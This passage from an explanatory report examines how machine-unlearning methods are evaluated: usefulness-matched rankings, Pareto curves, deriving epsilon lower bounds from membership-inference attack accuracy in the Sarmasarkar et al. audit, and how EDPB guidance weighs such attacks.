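SHA256 would have won on the average alone, with a model that had lost almost half its accuracy on general questions. It was disqualified for falling below the minimum standard, and AILS-NTUA won. SHA256's own paper, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), suggests that its method overfitted to the contest's hidden data, which was about twice the size of the public set.

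The rule probably also changed how teams worked. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that many stopped unlearning just before their models fell below the limit. A minimum standard excludes the worst models, but those that pass can still differ in usefulness, as do the models in the table that scored 0.443 and 0.471.

ZJUKLAB's attack score corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, so the attack could separate forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete removal. But the formula gives the same score for over-unlearning, which is at least as likely because the model could hardly reproduce the forgotten documents.

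Any form of matching also depends on how usefulness is tested. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that NPO did about as well as methods like RMU on multiple-choice questions, but much worse when the model had to write its own answers. Two models with the same MMLU score could therefore differ greatly in ordinary use.

### Plotting the whole curve

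An evaluator can run each method at many settings and plot forgetting against usefulness, instead of comparing methods at a single level of usefulness. Each method's best points form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where no setting can improve forgetting without reducing usefulness, or the reverse. If two methods' curves cross, the better choice depends on how much usefulness the developer can give up. In Wang and colleagues' results, the curve for gradient ascent apparently crosses those of some other methods.

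Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, argue that rankings are unreliable when they are based on a single version of each method. They plotted curves for seven methods on eight benchmarks, which took about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours of processor time. They scored each curve by the area under it, where 1 means that a method reaches the target without loss. Their own method, PINT, makes the model's internal state less informative about the next token of a forgotten text. It averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

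The curves suggest that poor settings ruined some of the models in earlier tables. Gradient ascent had ruined MUSE's news model, but with better settings it kept 83% of the model's usefulness while reducing word-for-word recall of the forgotten articles to the retrained model's level. The result still depends on how forgetting is measured. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead asked questions about the facts in those articles, every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before it matched retraining.

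Shkabrii and colleagues also found two problems with measuring usefulness. On TOFU, NPO and one other method appeared to make the model more useful than the original because they trained on answers that were also in the usefulness test, so the researchers capped usefulness at 100%. In another test, a model had learned the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people and had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. Its accuracy on those 256 people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19% after RMU, but only to 97% after PINT. A general test such as MMLU would probably miss this damage.

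The area under a curve is also a single number, and two curves that cross can have the same area. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) keeps the whole curve and averages usefulness over five runs at each level of forgetting, so it compares usefulness at equal forgetting rather than forgetting at equal usefulness. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports results with and without a limit on damage. It measures damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gives real text lower probabilities, and sets the limit at 10. Without the limit, GRU leaks least in one test, at 38% compared with 47% for the paper's own method, but its perplexity is 79 compared with about 3. Being on the frontier between leakage and damage doesn't prove that a method forgets, since one method is on it despite leaking 99.88%, because no other method did less damage.

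Neither curves nor matching can correct for a weak attack. Jeon and colleagues' sham method did well against a population attack with almost no loss of accuracy, so at equal usefulness it would have beaten most genuine methods. The competition's per-example test is much harder to pass, but it needs hundreds of unlearned models for each setting. Producing 512 unlearned models at each of 2,400 settings would take about 1.2 million unlearning runs, so evaluators who want both a strong attack and a full curve will have to use small models or only a few settings.

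## Attacks as a way to refute unlearning claims, 2026

Even a weak attack can disprove an unlearning claim, although its failure doesn't prove that unlearning worked. Certified unlearning comes with a stated epsilon, which limits how well any attacker can do. If an attack does better than that limit, the claim is false.

### From attack accuracy to epsilon

Suppose an attacker receives either an unlearned or a retrained model, with equal probability, and must tell which it is. Let a be the share of unlearned models the attacker recognises and b the share of retrained ones. The attacker then mistakes a share 1 − b of the retrained models for unlearned ones. When delta is zero, the definition of certified unlearning requires

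a ≤ e^ε · (1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a).

The attacker's accuracy p is the average of a and b. Adding the two inequalities gives p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p), which means that

p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or ε ≥ ln(p / (1 − p)).

A true accuracy of 75% therefore implies an epsilon of at least ln 3, about 1.10. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 2.20, and 99% at least 4.60.

An attack's separate error rates can give a stronger lower bound on epsilon than its accuracy does. If an attacker recognises 10% of unlearned models and wrongly flags only 0.1% of retrained ones, epsilon must be at least ln(0.10/0.001), or 4.6. The attacker's accuracy is just under 55%, which alone would imply only that epsilon is at least 0.2.

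These bounds hold for true rates, but an evaluator can only estimate those rates from a sample. Random guessing gets at least three out of four right 31% of the time, so 75% accuracy on four guesses doesn't show that the attack works. With 75 correct guesses out of 100, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 67%, which lowers the bound on epsilon from 1.10 to about 0.7. With 7,500 out of 10,000, the bound is 1.06.

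The same uncertainty limits the epsilon an attacker can establish, even if every guess is correct. A hundred correct guesses out of a hundred give a lower bound on epsilon of about 3.5. To establish a bound of 50 this way, an attacker would need about 10²² guesses without a mistake.

The conversion comes from research on differential privacy, where epsilon plays the same role. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that the formal guarantee limits how well an attack can perform, so an attack's measured error rates give a lower limit on epsilon. The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition also estimated epsilon from error rates, but used it to score entries.

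### Guessing many things about one model

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, get much higher bounds from a few runs by making the attacker guess many things about each model. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor fixes a retain set and divides a separate pool of candidate examples into batches.
2. The auditor chooses half of the batches at random, trains a model on them and the retain set, and then makes the model unlearn those batches. The other half never enters training.
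3. The attack examines the final model's outputs. It labels some batches "forgotten" and an equal number "never used", and abstains on the rest.
4. The auditor repeats this with new random choices and averages the number of correct guesses.
5. The auditor calculates the highest epsilon that this average rules out with 95% confidence.

There are 20 ways to choose three of six batches, so after perfect unlearning, an attacker would name the right choice 5% of the time. With 100 batches, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of them, so an attacker who names the right choice in even a few runs must have learned a great deal from the model.

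If M is the number of possible choices, the attacker's chance of naming the right one is at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

Suppose an attacker's true success rate with six batches is 95%. Then e^(2ε) must be at least 19 × 19 = 361, so epsilon is at least 2.94. If an attacker were right half the time with 100 batches, epsilon would be at least 33.

The audit also gives credit for partly correct guesses. A guess about all six batches matches one of the 20 choices on every batch, nine on four batches, nine on two and one on none. The auditor multiplies the limit above by these counts to find how often a guess could get each number of batches right at a given epsilon.

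### Why the formula contains two epsilons

Certified unlearning compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but the audit compares two unlearned models that forgot different batches. Both should be close to the same retrained model, because the retain set never changes. Suppose epsilon is ln 2, so that probabilities may differ by up to a factor of two, and retraining produces some outcome 8% of the time. One unlearned model may then produce it 16% of the time and the other 4%, a factor of four, or e^(2ε). The auditor therefore has to halve the epsilon measured between the two unlearned models to get a bound on the epsilon for certified unlearning.

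The same correction applies to RULI's test of privacy leakage, which also compares forgotten examples with ones the unlearned model never saw. Against GA+, that test identified 22.8% of vulnerable images at a 1% false positive rate. If those rates were exact, epsilon would be at least half of ln 22.8, or about 1.6. The attack's 69% accuracy would imply a lower bound of only 0.4.

### How the attack makes its guesses

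For methods without a guarantee, Sarmasarkar and colleagues fitted two bell curves to each candidate example, as U-LiRA does, using 50 trained and unlearned models for calibration. The attack adds up the evidence from the examples in each batch, labels the batches with the strongest evidence on either side, and abstains on the rest. They computed the attack's score from ten further runs.

For certified methods, the attack considered all 20 possible choices of batches. The researchers fitted a bell curve for each example under each choice, and the attack picked the choice that best fit all the outputs together. This can detect a faint signal spread over many examples.

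The bound is valid even if the bell curves fit badly. A bad fit causes the attack to make more mistakes, which lowers the bound, but it cannot make a sound method appear to break its guarantee. This is an advantage over using U-LiRA's score as a pass mark, where a bad fit can make leakage look like successful unlearning.

### The results

The CIFAR-100 audit used 4,500 candidate images and a small network trained to about 55% accuracy. It ran once with randomly chosen candidates and once with candidates from classes almost entirely absent from the retain set.

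They also trained a model to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays. Here the candidates were the lines of 33 of the 300 speaking roles, divided into 400 batches.

The table shows the lower bounds on epsilon for four methods that had no valid guarantee in these tests.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
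| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.2–14.4 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the forget set moved the weights, then reverses that movement in one step and adds noise. Alternating ascent and descent trains on the retain set as usual but occasionally takes a step that raises the loss on the forget set. The ranges for this method cover several settings.

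The two certified methods had very low bounds on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with their guarantees. *Model clipping* repeatedly limits the size of the weights and adds noise, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Its bound was about zero even when the claimed epsilon was 100,000. *Rewind-to-delete* returns to an earlier version of the model, continues training on only the retain set, and adds noise at the end.

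The Hessian-based method is the most useful case because its proof assumes a convex loss (shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. The method had the highest bound of all. Comparing accuracy on forgotten and test images, a much simpler check, also suggested that unlearning had failed. With random candidates, the model was 67% accurate on forgotten images but only 51% on the test set, a gap that retraining should not produce. After gradient ascent, the gap was only five points, so accuracy alone was much weaker evidence of failure.

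More noise lowered the bound for the Hessian-based method, but it also damaged the model.

| Noise added to each weight (standard deviation) | Lower bound on epsilon | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 19% |

### What a bound of 80 means

In this audit, an attacker who guesses on 3,000 of the 4,500 candidate images needs an accuracy of only about 66% to produce an epsilon bound of 80. So a bound of 80 does not mean that the attacker can identify every forgotten image with near certainty. For a single guess, 66% accuracy would imply an epsilon of only about 0.3.

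The number is large because it covers the removal of 2,250 images at once. Small leaks from each image add up until the attacker can rule out almost every possible choice of forget set. This result refutes a claim that the whole set left almost no trace, but it does not measure the risk to one person whose picture was in the set.

For the same reason, bounds from different set-ups are not comparable. On Shakespeare, the attack labelled only 100 of the 400 batches, so even perfect guesses would have given a bound of about 34. The bound of 16.1 for fine-tuning corresponds to about 88 correct guesses out of 100, which is a higher accuracy than the one that gave the bound of 80 on CIFAR-100.

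The number of guesses also changes the result for a single method. For gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, the bound rose from 30 with 200 guesses to 90 with 2,000, then fell to 67 with 4,000. More guesses can provide more evidence, but eventually the attacker has to label images it knows little about.

### Was the comparison with certified methods fair?

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between methods with and without guarantees. But they tested the methods without guarantees on CIFAR-100 using 4,500 batches of one image, and the certified methods using six batches of 750. With six batches and 100 runs, even perfect guesses would give a lower bound on epsilon of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have refuted a claimed epsilon of 10, let alone 100,000.

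Gradient ascent also looks much safer with large batches. Its bound fell from about 80–90 with one image per batch to at most 1.3 with 500. An auditor who tested only batches of 500 might have mistaken gradient ascent for a certified method.

Another result is better evidence of a real difference. The researchers tested a version of model clipping with too little noise for its proof to apply. With 100 images per batch and 40 guesses, gradient ascent had a bound of 13.3, while this version had a bound of 0.007 just after the first unlearning step. The noise evidently made the batches much harder to identify. But this version had no guarantee either, so a low bound does not show that a method has a valid proof.

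The rewind-to-delete result is weak evidence for another reason. Its proof requires every training step to use the full dataset, and the model trained this way was only about 4% accurate on CIFAR-100 before unlearning, so there may have been little to unlearn. Koloskova also helped to develop model clipping, so an audit by an independent team would be useful.

### Why a low bound proves little

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited simple models with convex losses to find out how much of the gap between the claimed epsilon and the bound came from a weak audit. The attacker could inspect the weights and had 200,000 test draws. For a linear regression with noise added to its weights, the bounds were 0.39, 2.5 and 9.5 for claimed epsilons of 1, 10 and 50. For a one-parameter model that used a Hessian-based method, the bound was 2.3 for a claimed epsilon of 100. For a logistic regression problem,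 the bound was zero.

A low bound can therefore mean that the method leaks little, that the attack is weak or that the audit had too few runs. Part of the gap may also come from the proof, which must cover the worst possible data and so may overstate the leakage on ordinary data. The audit can't separate these explanations. A high bound is easier to interpret, because luck would produce a falsely high one at most 5% of the time if the audit's assumptions hold.

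One of those assumptions is that delta is zero, which is stricter than what the certified methods guarantee. These methods add Gaussian noise, and the ratio between two Gaussian densities with different centres grows without limit in the tails. No finite epsilon can cover those tail outcomes, so the guarantees need a small delta to allow for them. Methods that add no noise can hardly meet the zero-delta standard either, because a single outcome that is possible after unlearning but impossible after retraining makes epsilon infinite.

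The researchers derived a version of the test for delta above zero, but it fails with many batches. Every possible set of guesses adds an allowance of delta, and 4,500 batches give more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ such sets, so even a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless. The bound of 142.5 therefore refutes only a guarantee with delta equal to zero, though it is still strong evidence that the Hessian-based method left detectable traces.

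Most unlearning methods come with no claimed epsilon for an attack to refute. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports an attack's AUC and its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and states that neither is a formal guarantee. It also treats lower values as better, which for AUC would reward over-unlearning.

### Who could run the audit

The attacker in this audit knows the model's initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the random noise that the method adds. Few outsiders would know this much, so the dispute over realistic attackers applies here too. The assumption is fair for testing a proof that is meant to hold against such an attacker, as the proofs for model clipping and rewind-to-delete are.

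The auditor must also retrain the model for every run. Each cycle of training and unlearning took 45 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 60 runs for a method without a guarantee would take two to two and a half days. The audit of model clipping needed 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 choices, plus 100 test runs. Those 1,100 runs would take about five to seven weeks at the same speed.

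In practice, this limits the audit to developers and to outside auditors with access to the training code, suitable data and enough computing power. They can use stand-in data, so they don't need to keep the records that people have asked to delete. For a large language model, they could audit the fine-tuning stage or a smaller version of the model, but neither audit would show that the full model had forgotten its pretraining data.

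A person who has requested deletion cannot run the audit by querying the company's model. The audit tests an unlearning procedure on newly trained models, not the one the company released, so even a successful audit would not establish whether the released model had unlearned that person's data.

### What weight European regulators give to attacks

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on how authorities should apply EU data protection law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers the related question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. It does not set out a test for unlearning, but it addresses what a failed attack can show.

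The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test, along with attempts to extract or reconstruct training data. It sets no required attack accuracy or epsilon. It says authorities should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests. Passing them is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested, and no single item on its list of evidence is conclusive.

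An average score fits poorly with the legal standard. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. The EDPB also expects more demanding tests for a public model than for one that only employees can use, and asks for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

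A later draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), notes that membership can be revealing in itself. In its example, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that a person named Alex belongs to a rowing club. An attack need not be perfectly accurate to count as effective, and success against one person can be enough, but the attacker has to be confident about which person it is. If an attack infers many salaries and gets only one right, with no way to tell which, the EDPB does not count it as effective.

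An attack that classifies 66% of thousands of images correctly can refute a claim of a small epsilon for the whole set, but it may not identify anyone with enough confidence to meet the EDPB's test. Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring true positives at a low false positive rate. The audit's attacker also knows far more than most outsiders are reasonably likely to learn. Such an audit would therefore give a regulator better evidence about the quality of a developer's method than about the danger to a particular person.

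The draft also describes a comparison similar to retraining. To decide whether an inference depends on someone's record, an assessor can compare data produced with and without that record. If the inference works equally well in both cases, the EDPB attributes it to general patterns in the population. This would prevent an assessor from concluding that a model had memorized a person's record when it had only learned from similar people.

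The guidelines are not final. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) were open for comment until the same date.

In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. When a developer has unintentionally collected sensitive data, such as health information, the EDPB asks for assurance that the model resists state-of-the-art privacy attacks. It adds that unlearning might one day replace output filters or retraining, if algorithms can *guarantee* the deletion of specific data. A failed membership inference attack cannot provide that guarantee, but a proof could, only if its assumptions hold for the model in use and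 the remaining epsilon and delta are small enough to count as deletion.
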